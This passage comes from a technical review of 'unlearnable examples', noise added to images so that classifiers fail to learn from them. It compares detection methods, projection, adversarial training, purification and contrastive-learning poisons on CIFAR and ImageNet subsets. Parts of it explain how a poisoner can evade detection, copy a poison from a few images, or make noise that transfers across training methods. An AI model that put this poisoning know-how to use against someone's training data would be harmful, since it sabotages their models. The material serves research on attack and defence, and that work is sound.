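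Small collections of large images cause a different problem for the linear test. If each image has at least as many values as the dataset has images, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. The 100-class ImageNet subset meets this condition at 224 by 224 pixels, so a linear classifier should fit even the clean subset perfectly if it trains for long enough. The trainer could shrink the images first, but this would average neighbouring pixels and might remove part of the noise.

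The accuracies also depend on the training settings. On clean TinyImageNet, the linear classifier reached 49.38% and the two-layer network only 7.24%, although a two-layer network can represent everything a linear one can. This is probably because Zhu and colleagues used data augmentation with the two-layer network, which they recommend for cases where augmentation has spoiled linear separability. The shift test also depends on the size of the shift. When they brightened the images by 0.2 instead of 0.5, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 was 75.69%, so the test would wrongly flag the clean data as poisoned.

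### Noise that simple networks cannot fit

Stronger augmentation makes the two-layer test fail. Zhu and colleagues randomly cropped and resized the images, flipped them, changed their colours and turned some of them grey. The two-layer network then fitted 27.41% of clean CIFAR-10 images, 27.28% of those with sample-wise error-minimizing noise and 27.27% of those with the robust version. Class-wise noise made of 16 regions still stood out slightly in this one comparison, at 35.20%, so a trainer who knew the clean figure might have become suspicious.

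The trainer can avoid this failure by switching the augmentation off during the detection test. The augmentation also weakens the poison. A ResNet-18 trained with the augmentation reached 75.62% accuracy on clean test images despite sample-wise error-minimizing noise, and 77.20% despite 16-region noise.

An experiment on defence gave a more troubling result for detection. Zhu and colleagues wanted to stop a deep network from relying on whatever a simple one could learn. They trained a two-layer network adversarially on poisoned data, then added noise that made this network misclassify the images. With error-maximizing poison, accuracy in two of the detection tests fell to 32.53% and 37.81%, far below the threshold. But a ResNet-18 trained on these images, with only flips and crops as augmentation, reached just 28.74% accuracy on clean test images.

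The data therefore remained harmful after it became hard to detect. A poisoner could try the same method, although the extra noise would use some of the noise budget. The paper's claim that its tests identify all existing unlearnable examples applies to poisons not designed to evade them.

### Sorting individual images

In *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) present a method for finding the poisoned images, so that a trainer who knows a dataset is partly poisoned can keep the clean ones. The method works because networks learn most poisoning noise faster than they learn the content of the images. When the researchers trained a network on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, its accuracy on new poisoned images rose to nearly 100% within a few epochs for error-minimizing and one-pixel noise. Its accuracy on new clean images rose much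 more slowly.

The method starts by treating every image as suspect. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Train a new ResNet-18 with 20 possible labels on one half, and stop early. Ten of the labels are the original classes, such as "frog", and the other ten are for images already judged clean, such as "clean frog".
3. Test the network on the other half. If it gets a suspect frog picture wrong, change that picture's label to "clean frog".
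4. Repeat with a new random split and a new network.
5. Once, after several rounds, train a network only on the images that are still suspect and test it on those judged clean. If it recognises the original class of an image, make that image suspect again.
6. Stop when a round relabels fewer than 2% of the images. Those that still have their original labels count as poisoned.

The extra labels widen the gap between the two groups. Once the network has seen some examples labelled "clean frog", it tends to give the remaining clean frog images that label too. This counts as a mistake, which removes those images from the suspect group. Poisoned frog images stay in the group because the network associates their noise with "frog". Without the extra labels, average detection accuracy for error-minimizing noise fell from 94.3% to 85.3%.

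Early stopping was less clearly useful. With 40% of the images poisoned, the method sorted 88.9% of them correctly with early stopping and 96.5% without it. Early stopping helped when 60% or 80% of the images were poisoned.

Yu and colleagues report false acceptance and false rejection rates, but under the paper's definitions these rates do not agree with the accuracies in the same tables. They do agree if the false acceptance rate is the share of flagged images that are clean and the false rejection rate is the share of unflagged images that are poisoned. The next table converts the CIFAR-10 results on that basis. Each cell gives the percentage of poisoned images that the method flags, followed by the percentage of clean images that it wrongly flags.

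| Noise | Form | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | class-wise | 58 / 1 | 83 / 0 | 94 / 3 | 95 / 0 |
| Error-minimizing | sample-wise | 18 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 97 / 6 | 100 / 9 |
| Robust error-minimizing | sample-wise | 2 / 1 | 58 / 2 | 93 / 26 | 98 / 38 |
| Drawn around a class centre | class-conditional | 7 / 3 | 52 / 1 | 94 / 6 | 98 / 13 |
| Autoregressive | one rule per class | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 98 / 82 |

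When few images are poisoned, class-wise noise is the easiest kind to find. With 20% of the data poisoned, the method finds 58% of the images with a fixed pixel, which is class-wise, but only 18% of those with error-minimizing noise, which is presumably sample-wise here. When 60% or more of the data is poisoned, it finds nearly all the poisoned images with either kind, though it wrongly flags fewer clean images with the fixed pixel.

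This advantage does not hold on the other datasets. The same conversion for 20% poisoning on CIFAR-100 gives 11% for the fixed pixel and 17% for error-minimizing noise. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, it gives 79% and 94%, with about 7% of the clean images wrongly flagged in both cases. The two kinds of noise also come from different algorithms. Yu and colleagues did not test class-wise error-minimizing noise, so their results cannot separate the effect of the noise's form from that of the algorithm.

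The method barely works on autoregressive noise. It finds almost nothing when up to 60% of the data is poisoned, and at 80% it flags about 95% of the whole dataset, including most of the clean images. Its accuracy at that level is 82.4%, only slightly better than the 80% it would get by calling every image poisoned. Yu and colleagues suggest that this noise is harder to detect because it is more complex and not linearly separable. The two-layer and shift tests easily detected fully poisoned data of this kind, so noise can be easy to detect in a dataset as a whole and still hard to detect in single images.

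False positives matter more as the share of clean images shrinks. When 80% of CIFAR-10 carries robust error-minimizing noise, the method wrongly flags 38% of the 10,000 clean images, so a trainer who discarded every flagged image would lose about 3,800 clean ones. The experiments covered datasets with 20% to 80% poisoned images, so they do not show how many images the method would flag in an entirely clean dataset.

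A trainer can also try to clean the flagged images instead of discarding them. Yu and colleagues did this with DiffPure, which uses an image-generating diffusion model to remove noise. They averaged the final accuracy over the five kinds of noise in the table. With 60% of the data poisoned, accuracy was 91.78% with no countermeasure, 85.64% after cleaning every image and 92.17% after cleaning only the flagged ones. With 80% poisoned, the figures were 87.47%, 85.91% and 90.61%. Cleaning every image did the most harm with one-pixel noise, where accuracy fell to about 70%. Cleaning only the flagged images avoids that loss, but it improves on no countermeasure by only 0.4 points at 60% and about 3 points at 80%.

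## Recovering and removing a class pattern

A trainer who learns a class's noise pattern can remove it from every image in that class. They can find the pattern by comparing one poisoned image with its original, or by analysing the poisoned images alone. Class-wise noise is the most vulnerable to both methods, but some sample-wise noise is similar enough within a class to be vulnerable too.

### Subtraction and averaging

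With class-wise noise, anyone who obtains one leaked original can subtract it from its poisoned copy to get δ_y, the pattern added to every image in the class. The recovered pattern is slightly wrong wherever the noise would have pushed a pixel value outside the range 0 to 255. A value of 253, for example, can rise only by 2. A second leaked original will usually correct these errors.

Sample-wise noise rules out this shortcut, but a trainer with a few hundred pairs of original and protected images can learn to remove the noise. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *BridgePure* that the trainer may not need a leak to get these pairs. If the poisoner uses a public protection tool, the trainer can make pairs by running similar clean photographs through it. Wang and colleagues used such pairs to train a diffusion bridge, a generative model that learns to turn protected images back into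 originals in many small steps, and then used it to clean other protected images.

With 500 pairs from CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 23.79% to 93.64% for error-minimizing noise (probably the sample-wise form), compared with 94.01% on clean data. Autoregressive noise was no harder to remove, with accuracy reaching 93.86%, even though every image has its own random start. Error-maximizing noise and robust error-minimizing noise were harder to remove, at 86.81% and 84.34%, but 4,000 pairs brought both above 92%. Sample-wise noise therefore raises the number of pairs a trainer needs from one per class to a few hundred in total, which is a small obstacle if the tool is public.

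Without any original, the trainer can average the poisoned images of a class. The average is

μ_y + δ_y + sampling error,

where μ_y is the true mean image of the class. On a scale from 0 to 1, pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a spread (standard deviation) of about 0.25. Averaging 5,000 images reduces the sampling error to 0.25/√5,000, or about 0.0035, while noise of 8/255 is about 0.031. The pattern is therefore nearly nine times as large as the error.

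But the average gives only the sum of μ_y and δ_y. To separate them, the trainer needs to know what an average clean frog picture looks like. Estimating this from 100 clean frog pictures found elsewhere would leave an error of 0.025, almost as large as the noise. Small classes also have a larger sampling error. For a person with 50 protected photographs, it is about 0.035, which is larger than the noise.

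In their 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues examined class averages, which showed the coloured blocks of Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise and the altered pixel of the one-pixel method. The averages were blurry and still contained traces of the pictures. Subtracting each class's average from its training images failed as a countermeasure, as ResNet-18 then reached only 13.05% accuracy with the synthetic noise and 12.62% with the one-pixel method.

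The trainer can't subtract the class average from new pictures, because their classes are unknown. The subtraction also creates a new shortcut. If x + δ_y is a poisoned picture and μ_y is the average of the clean pictures in its class, subtracting μ_y + δ_y leaves x − μ_y, which is the clean picture with a different fixed pattern for its class. With the one-pixel method, the altered pixel has the same colour throughout the class, so subtracting the average sets it to exactly zero in every image of that class, which a network can learn as easily as the original colour.

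### Projecting the pattern away

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' own method, orthogonal projection, avoids both problems. It relies on the fact that much of this noise is, as Yu and colleagues found, almost linearly separable, so a linear classifier trained on the poisoned images should pick it up. For a dataset with K classes, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on the poisoned images and their labels. Its weights form a matrix W with one column per class, and each column has as many entries as an image has values.
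2. Compute the QR decomposition W = QR. The columns of Q have length 1, are at right angles to one another, and span the same K directions as the columns of W.
3. Replace each image x with x − QQᵀx, which removes everything in the image that lies along those directions.
4. Train the deep network on the result.

If a class pattern lies entirely within the K directions, then QQᵀδ_y = δ_y, and

(x + δ_y) − QQᵀ(x + δ_y) = x − QQᵀx.

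The calculation gives the same result for the poisoned image and the clean one. It doesn't use the label, so the trainer can also apply it to new images.

Suppose there are two classes, frog and truck, and each image has only two values. The frog pattern is (3, 4) and the truck pattern is (−3, −4). A linear classifier can tell the patterns apart using the single direction q = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The table shows the image (1, −2) with the frog pattern added, with the truck pattern added, and without any noise.

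| | No noise | Frog pattern | Truck pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, −2) | (4, 2) | (−2, −6) |
| Amount along q | −1 | 4 | −6 |
| Image after projection | (1.6, −1.2) | (1.6, −1.2) | (1.6, −1.2) |

Subtracting 4q = (2.4, 3.2) from (4, 2) gives the last row for the frog pattern. All three versions end up the same, so a network can no longer use the pattern. The picture also changes, from (1, −2) to (1.6, −1.2), because it loses its own component along q.

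In practice, the classifier finds the patterns only approximately. If a pattern points 10 degrees away from the directions the trainer removes, about 17% of its amplitude remains. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues train the linear classifier for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and report that longer training often makes the result worse, possibly because the classifier overfits.

The next table gives ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with adversarial training for comparison.

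| Noise | Form | No countermeasure | Projection | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | – | 94.37 | 90.16 | 87.16 |
| Error-minimizing | class-wise | 14.49 | 89.98 | 85.56 |
| Random | class-wise | 10.03 | 90.37 | 86.36 |
| 4 regions | class-wise | 10.32 | 86.87 | 85.74 |
| One pixel | class-wise | 15.35 | 87.94 | 11.77 |
| Synthetic | class-conditional | 25.75 | 87.99 | 86.18 |
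| NTGA | sample-wise | 40.78 | 82.21 | 84.85 |
| Error-minimizing | sample-wise | 24.56 | 65.17 | 85.64 |
| Robust error-minimizing | sample-wise | 26.86 | 25.83 | 87.07 |
| Error-maximizing | sample-wise | 7.96 | 14.74 | 85.32 |
| Autoregressive | one rule per class | 13.77 | 13.03 | 84.09 |

After projection, accuracy with class-wise error-minimizing noise or random class noise is practically the same as with clean data that has also been projected. The remaining gap of about four points to unprojected clean data comes from the projection itself. With the sample-wise version of the error-minimizing noise, accuracy is another 25 points lower. This is the clearest evidence that class-wise noise is easier to remove, since both versions come from the same algorithm.

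The synthetic noise behaves like class-wise noise here, although every image has a different pattern. The noise consists of a few flat patches, so ten directions may cover most of what distinguishes the classes. Varying the noise within a class therefore doesn't prevent projection from removing it if the variation is simple.

Most of the failures happen because the linear classifier does not find the noise underneath the photographs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the poisoned images and got 62.40% training accuracy with error-maximizing noise and 53.97% with autoregressive noise, compared with 53.94% for clean images. In both poisoned cases, the weights resembled those learned from clean data, so the projection removed parts of the pictures and left the noise.

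Sample-wise error-minimizing noise needs another explanation, because a linear classifier fitted 100% of those images. The patterns within a class share only about a third of their amplitude, so removing ten directions leaves most of each pattern in place. The remainder could still help a deep network identify the class. Projection worked well against NTGA, although only 31.48% of its images were linearly separable in this test. Zhu, Yu and Gao had measured 97.39%, which fits that success better.

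Projection also raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 12.19% to 76.01% with class-wise error-minimizing noise and from 25.39% to 60.15% with sample-wise error-minimizing noise. On clean data, projection lowered accuracy from 84.99% to 74.14%.

With more classes, the projection severely reduces the accuracy of models trained on clean data. On CIFAR-100, the trainer removes 100 of 3,072 dimensions, and ResNet-18's accuracy drops from 74.14% to 26.78%. Accuracy after projection is higher when the training data is poisoned, at 41.83% for class-wise error-minimizing noise and 51.23% for random class noise. This would make sense if the linear classifier mostly learns the noise when there is some. On clean data, it learns the image features that best predict the class, and the projection then removes them. A trainer should therefore check for poisoning before using this method. In larger photographs,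 100 directions are a much smaller share of the dimensions, so accuracy may drop less.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that class-wise noise gives publishers a false sense of security, and mention Peng and Chen's reversible lock as an example. They did not test that lock, which scales pixel values as well as shifting them.

In the original orthogonal projection procedure, the trainer changes the images once, before training the deep network. The only extra computation is training the linear classifier and making one pass over the data. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) instead lists orthogonal projection among methods that act during backpropagation.

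### Adversarial training

Adversarial training gives nearly the same accuracy with either form of noise. With error-minimizing noise, accuracy is 85.64% for the sample-wise form and 85.56% for the class-wise form. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures are 58.29% and 60.31%, compared with 59.23% for clean data.

The trainer's adversarial changes can be as large as the poisoner's noise, which probably explains why it matters so little whether the noise is class-wise or sample-wise. If every frog picture contains δ_frog, the adversarial step can cancel it by adding −δ_frog. It can cancel a separate pattern on each image in the same way, so the network can't rely on either kind of noise. The one-pixel method defeats adversarial training because it changes its pixel by much more than 8/255.

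Even robust error-minimizing noise, designed to survive adversarial training, left accuracy at 87.07%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute this to changes in the training settings.

The main drawback of adversarial training is the computation it requires. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 229 minutes for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, compared with 16 minutes for ordinary training on the same graphics card. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean data by about seven points. Projection is faster and more accurate for class-wise noise on CIFAR-10, but adversarial training recovers much more accuracy for most sample-wise noise.

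### Compression and purification

A trainer can also process the images without looking for a class pattern. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) reports that simple compression weakens all 12 poisoning methods it tested. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and greyscale conversion discards colour.

Yu, Wang and colleagues tested JPEG compression at several quality levels alongside their own method, which uses a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder encodes an image x as a short code and reconstructs the image from it as x̂. A penalty limits how much information the code can hold. When the limit is tight, x̂ loses most of the noise and some of the picture, so the difference x − x̂ contains most of the noise.

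A second decoder tries to predict this difference. It receives the image's code z plus a learned vector u_y for the image's class, and outputs an estimate p̂ of the noise. All parts train together to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖(x − x̂) − p̂‖² + λ · max(KL, target),

where KL measures how much information the code holds and the target sets the limit. The class vector lets the decoder store what the noise patterns of a class have in common, while the code allows for differences between images.

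The full procedure has two stages:

1. Train the autoencoder with a tight limit and subtract the estimated noise from every image.
2. Train a new autoencoder on the results with a looser limit, subtract its estimate as well, and use its reconstructions of the cleaned images as the training set.

The table gives ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. "Subtraction only" means that the trainer stops after the first stage.

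| Noise | JPEG, quality 70 | JPEG, quality 30 | JPEG, quality 10 | Subtraction only | Full purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 59.81 | 79.01 | 77.33 | 41.57 | 88.95 |
| Synthetic | 29.19 | 42.11 | 79.91 | 93.47 | 91.20 |
| Error-minimizing | 42.23 | 70.48 | 85.61 | 78.96 | 91.42 |
| NTGA | 60.19 | 66.83 | 78.97 | 12.78 | 89.21 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 63.39 | 77.73 | 84.40 | 25.44 | 86.38 |
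| Error-maximizing | 57.45 | 84.82 | 84.99 | 21.12 | 90.48 |
| Autoregressive | 80.01 | 89.17 | 84.97 | 11.49 | 91.77 |

Yu, Wang and colleagues call the synthetic and one-pixel noise class-wise and the rest sample-wise. The error-minimizing noise in the table is therefore sample-wise, and there is no class-wise version to compare it with.

JPEG compression and projection have opposite strengths. Projection fails completely on autoregressive noise, but mild compression brings accuracy to 80%. Projection easily removes synthetic noise, which survives all but the strongest compression. Projection removes what the images of a class share, while JPEG mainly removes fine detail, whether or not the images share it. JPEG compression at quality 10 visibly degrades the images and limits accuracy to about 85% even on clean data.

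Greyscale conversion doesn't separate class-wise from sample-wise noise either. On CIFAR-100, it gave 71.59% accuracy without added noise, 48.83% with error-minimizing noise, 44.18% with synthetic noise, 23.09% with autoregressive noise, 19.33% with the one-pixel method and 9.69% with error-maximizing noise. The software used to generate the noise also affects the result. Yu, Wang and colleagues generated their error-minimizing noise with code from the designers of robust error-minimizing noise, and it withstood greyscale conversion better than *Image Shortcut Squeezing* had reported.

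The "subtraction only" column comes closest to recovering a class pattern, and it shows much the same order as projection. The synthetic noise almost disappears, and accuracy with sample-wise error-minimizing noise rises to 78.96%. Autoregressive and error-maximizing noise remain effective. The one-pixel result is surprisingly low for a class-wise method, probably because the method sets the pixel to a fixed colour, so the amount it adds depends on the pixel's original value. Subtracting a fixed pattern can't restore those values.

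Copying a poison is easier than removing it. Yu, Wang and colleagues added their estimated noise to clean images and trained a network on the result. With their estimate of the autoregressive noise, the network reached only 12.9% accuracy, even though subtracting the same estimate from the poisoned images had not helped. The estimate must contain enough of the noise to poison clean images, while subtracting it must leave enough behind to keep the original images poisoned. They also learned to generate error-minimizing noise from 500 poisoned images, 1% of CIFAR-10. When they added it to the other 99%, accuracy fell to 10.09%.

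The full procedure works for all seven kinds of noise in the table, mostly because the final reconstruction doesn't depend on a shared pattern. It lowers accuracy on clean data only from 94.57% to 93.29%, and takes 41 minutes including training the classifier. When Wang and colleagues repeated the purification, their results were lower for every kind of noise except the one-pixel method. The result for error-maximizing noise fell the most, to 83.22%.

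Partly poisoned data complicates all these methods. If only a fifth of the frog pictures carry the pattern, it appears at a fifth of its strength in the class average, and subtracting it from every picture would leave its negative on the clean ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues therefore try to identify the poisoned images before cleaning them. They reached 92.26% accuracy when 80% of CIFAR-10 carried error-minimizing noise and 93.50% when 20% did. Huang and colleagues had obtained about 94% at the 20% level with no countermeasure, so cleaning the images was probably not worthwhile there.

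### Retraining the last layer

A trainer who can't remove the noise may still get something useful from a poisoned network. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by retraining only the final layer on 5,000 clean images. The table gives their best clean test accuracy from any epoch, in per cent.

| Network | Untrained | Error-minimizing, class-wise | Error-minimizing, sample-wise | Random, class-wise | Error-maximizing, sample-wise |
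|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 35.97 | 34.09 | 39.56 | 66.79 | 69.99 |
| VGG-16 | 35.69 | 30.47 | 37.84 | 72.08 | 64.73 |
| GoogLeNet | 48.08 | 36.32 | 41.08 | 62.19 | 71.70 |
| Vision transformer | 37.40 | 44.90 | 49.57 | 55.58 | 68.97 |

How the poisoner made the noise matters much more here than whether it is class-wise. Class-wise error-minimizing noise leaves the trainer the least to use, but random class-wise noise leaves far more than sample-wise error-minimizing noise. This is almost the reverse of what happened with projection, where the two class-wise poisons gave nearly the same result.

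The type of noise also affects when the useful features appear. With random class noise, they are available only in the first epochs. With error-maximizing noise, they improve throughout training, and the final ResNet-18 still reaches almost 70% accuracy after its last layer is replaced. That noise contains real features of other classes, so the network learns something about them even though its predictions are wrong. A photographer who sees a test accuracy below 10% could therefore wrongly conclude that the network learned nothing from the pictures.

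ResNet-18 trained with class-wise error-minimizing noise was about two points less accurate than an untrained network, but its lowest test loss was better, at 2.037 compared with 2.379. These figures therefore don't prove that training made the network worse.

The test measures what the network has learned. It is a poor way for a trainer to recover accuracy, because anyone with 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images could train a new ResNet-18 on those alone and reach about 82.6%, which is higher than any figure in the table.

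### What the poisoner can change

The poisoner can make a shared pattern harder to recover, but most changes weaken the noise or expose it to a different countermeasure.

Using two patterns per class, chosen at random for each image, should make averaging and projection less effective. The class average then contains (δ₁ + δ₂)/2, and removing it leaves half the difference between the patterns, added to some images and subtracted from the others. If the two patterns are unrelated, this remainder has about 71% of the original amplitude. It would be difficult to fit with a linear classifier because its sign varies within the class, but a deep network might still learn it. Using two patterns also weakens the poison, especially against Fast AutoAugment, as Huang and colleagues showed by mixing two sets. A leaked original would still reveal one of the patterns, and the trainer could then look for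 other images that contain it.

Adding separate random noise to each image weakens the poison much less, judging by Huang and colleagues' test. Averaging still recovers the class pattern, because over 5,000 images it reduces uniform random noise of up to 8/255 to less than 0.0003. But the noise complicates subtraction. If the trainer has one leaked original, the difference between the poisoned image and that original is δ_y + u₁, where u₁ is the random noise on that image. Subtracting this difference from the whole class removes δ_y but adds −u₁ to every image, which creates a new random class pattern. Since random class patterns are also strong poisons, the trainer would need to average the differences from several leaked images first.

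Placing a smaller pattern at different positions in different images blurs it in the class average. A 16 by 16 patch can occupy 289 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, so most of its detail averages out. Patches of this size still worked in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but anyone who has the clean original of one poisoned image can recover the whole patch by comparing the two.

Making the noise stronger does little to prevent its removal and makes it easier to see. Huang and colleagues tripled their noise to 24/255, and adversarial training with changes of up to 8/255 still reached 79% accuracy. Yu, Wang and colleagues tested five kinds of noise with larger budgets, mostly 16/255, and their purification brought average accuracy to 87.63%.

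Combining different kinds of noise is more effective. With the one-pixel method and error-minimizing noise together, accuracy was 39.43% after projection and 12.22% after adversarial training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe the error-minimizing noise as class-wise in one place but list the combination with the sample-wise poisons. The sample-wise description fits the result better, because projection easily removes both the pixel and class-wise noise when each is used alone. However, the altered pixel far exceeds the usual noise budget and may be visible.

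The poisoner can also use noise without a shared pattern, such as error-maximizing or autoregressive noise. These withstand projection, but each takes over an hour to prepare for CIFAR-10, and they do not withstand adversarial training or purification.

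## Contrastive training, where labels are not used

In nearly all the experiments so far, the network learns from labelled images, so noise that reveals the label can serve as a shortcut. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. The trainer makes two randomly altered views of every image in a batch, for example by cropping it, changing its colours or turning it grey. The network converts each view into a list of numbers, called its features. It learns to give two views of the same image similar features and, in most versions, views of different images dissimilar ones. After this training, the trainer freezes the network and fits a linear classifier to the features, which is called linear probing. This step needs labels but cannot change the features.

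SimCLR is a common version. For a view with features u, its loss is

−log( e^(u·v/τ) / (e^(u·v/τ) + Σ e^(u·wₖ/τ)) ),

where v stands for the features of the image's other view, each wₖ for those of a view of another image, and τ is a constant. The loss is low when u is much more similar to v than to any wₖ. MoCo uses a similar loss, while BYOL only matches the two views and never compares them with other images. MoCo and BYOL also pass the second view through a momentum encoder, a copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the network's own.

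### Optimizing noise against the contrastive loss

He, Zha and Katabi (2022) adapted error-minimizing noise to contrastive training in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, making both class-wise and sample-wise versions. As in Huang and colleagues' algorithm, the poisoner alternates between training a source model and adjusting the noise, with the same budget and step size, but both steps now lower the contrastive loss. For class-wise noise, the poisoner sums the gradients of all images of a class in the batch and uses the sum to update the shared pattern.

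Only the class-wise version uses labels, so a poisoner with unlabelled photographs can make only the sample-wise one.

The poisoner adds the noise before the trainer creates the views, so both views contain it. The gradient therefore has two parts:

dL/dδ = (∂L/∂u)(∂u/∂δ) + (∂L/∂v)(∂v/∂δ).

In ordinary MoCo or BYOL training, no gradient passes through the momentum encoder, because its weights come from averaging. A poisoner who also blocked this gradient would lose the second term, which captures the noise's effect on one of the views. When He and colleagues included the term, it lowered MoCo's accuracy from 74.8% to 55.1% with sample-wise noise and from 71.6% to 61.9% with class-wise noise. It lowered BYOL's from 79.9% to 59.6% with sample-wise noise and from 66.7% to 56.9% with class-wise noise. The gradient also has to pass through the random alterations, because they change the noise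 too. If a view is 20% brighter than the image, for example, its noise is 20% stronger.

Class-wise noise should take far less computation. With the published settings, the sample-wise version needs 60,000 updates of the source model and 300,000 batch updates of the noise, while the class-wise version needs 4,000 of each. However, He et al. report only one range of running times for CIFAR, 8 to 12 hours on four graphics cards.

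### Accuracy with each form

The table shows the clean test accuracy (%) of a ResNet-18 after linear probing. The poisoner and the trainer use the same contrastive method.

| Dataset | Method | Clean data | Sample-wise | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 91.8 | 44.9 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo | 91.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 92.2 | 59.6 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 63.6 | 19.9 | 34.7 |
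| CIFAR-100 | MoCo | 65.2 | 21.8 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 65.3 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | SimCLR | 69.3 | 48.2 | 55.6 |

Sample-wise noise lowers accuracy more than class-wise noise with SimCLR and MoCo, by up to 23 points with SimCLR and 7 to 20 with MoCo. Class-wise noise is slightly stronger with BYOL. Chance is too low a baseline for linear probing, and none of these accuracies is near it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached about 36% on CIFAR-10 by fitting a last layer to an untrained ResNet-18, so a network at 44.9% has learned little that is useful.

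The poisoner may not know which method the trainer will use. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for every combination of the poisoner's and trainer's methods, with the trainer's methods in the order SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL.

| Noise made with | Sample-wise | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 44.9 / 82.0 / 85.4 | 68.0 / 68.4 / 67.2 |
| MoCo | 54.9 / 55.1 / 71.1 | 60.9 / 61.9 / 59.5 |
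| BYOL | 65.1 / 64.2 / 59.6 | 60.7 / 61.8 / 56.9 |

Sample-wise noise made with SimCLR is the strongest against SimCLR but nearly useless against BYOL. The effect of class-wise noise varies much less between training methods, and the version made with BYOL keeps accuracy at or below 61.8% against all of them. He et al. noticed that the class-wise patterns made with all three contrastive methods look like similar chessboards, which may be why they transfer so well.

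### What the network gains from each pattern

A pattern unique to one image is an ideal shortcut for contrastive learning. Both views of the image contain it and no other image does, so a network that recognises it can match the views without learning what the picture shows. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) describes a similar effect, in which random bits shared by the two views suppressed useful features. Preliminary tests with BYOL showed the same problem.

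A class pattern also helps to match two views, but it cannot distinguish one frog picture from another. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, about 50 others have the same pattern. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) makes the general point that a feature cannot distinguish the matching view from the others if all of them share it. A SimCLR network can therefore still lower its loss by learning how frog pictures differ, which may help it to recognise frogs. BYOL's loss does not require the network to tell images apart, so this weakness of class patterns should not matter there. This fits the small class-wise lead with BYOL in the first table.

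However, the number of images sharing a pattern cannot explain the whole gap. With 100 classes, each pattern appears on only about five images in a batch of 512, so class-wise noise should be almost as effective as sample-wise noise if this were the only cause. On CIFAR-100 with SimCLR, it was still 15 points weaker. Sample-wise noise may also work better because the poisoner can fit each pattern to its own image.

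He and colleagues measured the shortcut directly in SimCLR networks. The features of two poisoned views were almost identical, while those of two clean views of one image were often far apart, so the network had learned to match the noise. The difference between poisoned and clean images was larger with sample-wise noise, in line with its greater effect on accuracy.

### Noise made for supervised training

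Ordinary error-minimizing noise hardly affects contrastive learning. He and colleagues measured accuracies of 91.3% with SimCLR, 90.9% with MoCo and 91.6% with BYOL. They do not state whether the noise was class-wise or sample-wise, but it reduced supervised accuracy to 19.9%, which matches Huang and colleagues' sample-wise result. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, found similar accuracies of 89.2% to 91.4% with three contrastive methods.

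There is no equally direct result for class-wise error-minimizing noise, but other class-wise patterns also had little effect. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) measured 86.7% accuracy with the one-pixel method and 90.6% with Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise, compared with 91.3% on clean data. They fitted the linear classifier to poisoned images, so it could have used the patterns to predict the labels. Since it still did well on clean images, the features probably contained little trace of the patterns.

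The choice of images for linear probing matters more for error-maximizing noise than for contrastive noise. With error-maximizing noise, SimCLR reached 81.5% accuracy in He and colleagues' test, which used clean images for probing, but only 48.4% or 41.5% in Wang and colleagues' test, depending on whether the attack was targeted. Contrastive noise did similar harm with either choice. It damages the features themselves, whereas probing with clean labelled images can recover useful information from a network trained on error-maximizing noise.

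Error-minimizing noise fails partly because contrastive learning alters images more strongly than poisoners prepare it for. Wang and colleagues kept the supervised loss but generated sample-wise noise with stronger crops, colour changes and greyscale conversion. SimCLR's accuracy fell to 52.4%, and supervised accuracy was 18.9%. Strengthening only the greyscale conversion lowered SimCLR's accuracy to 58.7%, which is consistent with how easily greyscale conversion removes ordinary error-minimizing noise. Their method took 2.7 hours on one graphics card, compared with 48 hours for contrastive noise made with SimCLR. They did not try a class-wise version.

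### The effect on supervised training

A trainer who has labels can switch to supervised training. Class-wise contrastive noise still works in that case because it also reveals the label. He et al. measured supervised accuracies of 10.0% to 10.2% on CIFAR-10, regardless of which contrastive method they used to make the noise.

Sample-wise contrastive noise has almost no effect. Ren and colleagues measured accuracy between 92.6% and 93.5%, compared with 93.79% on clean data. This form of the algorithm never uses labels, and He and colleagues found that its noise was not linearly separable by class. Their claim that contrastive poisoning is effective against both kinds of training is therefore true only of the class-wise form.

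Wang and colleagues report one apparent exception. Supervised accuracy was 94.5% with contrastive noise made with SimCLR or MoCo, but 11.0% with noise made with BYOL. On CIFAR-100, the BYOL noise left accuracy at 74.7%, close to the clean 77.4%. They say they focus on sample-wise attacks, but 11.0% is the accuracy class-wise noise would produce, so they may have used it here.

Ren and colleagues combined the advantages of the two forms by giving sample-wise contrastive noise a common part within each class. They added a term to the loss that averages

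(σᵢ + σⱼ) / dᵢⱼ

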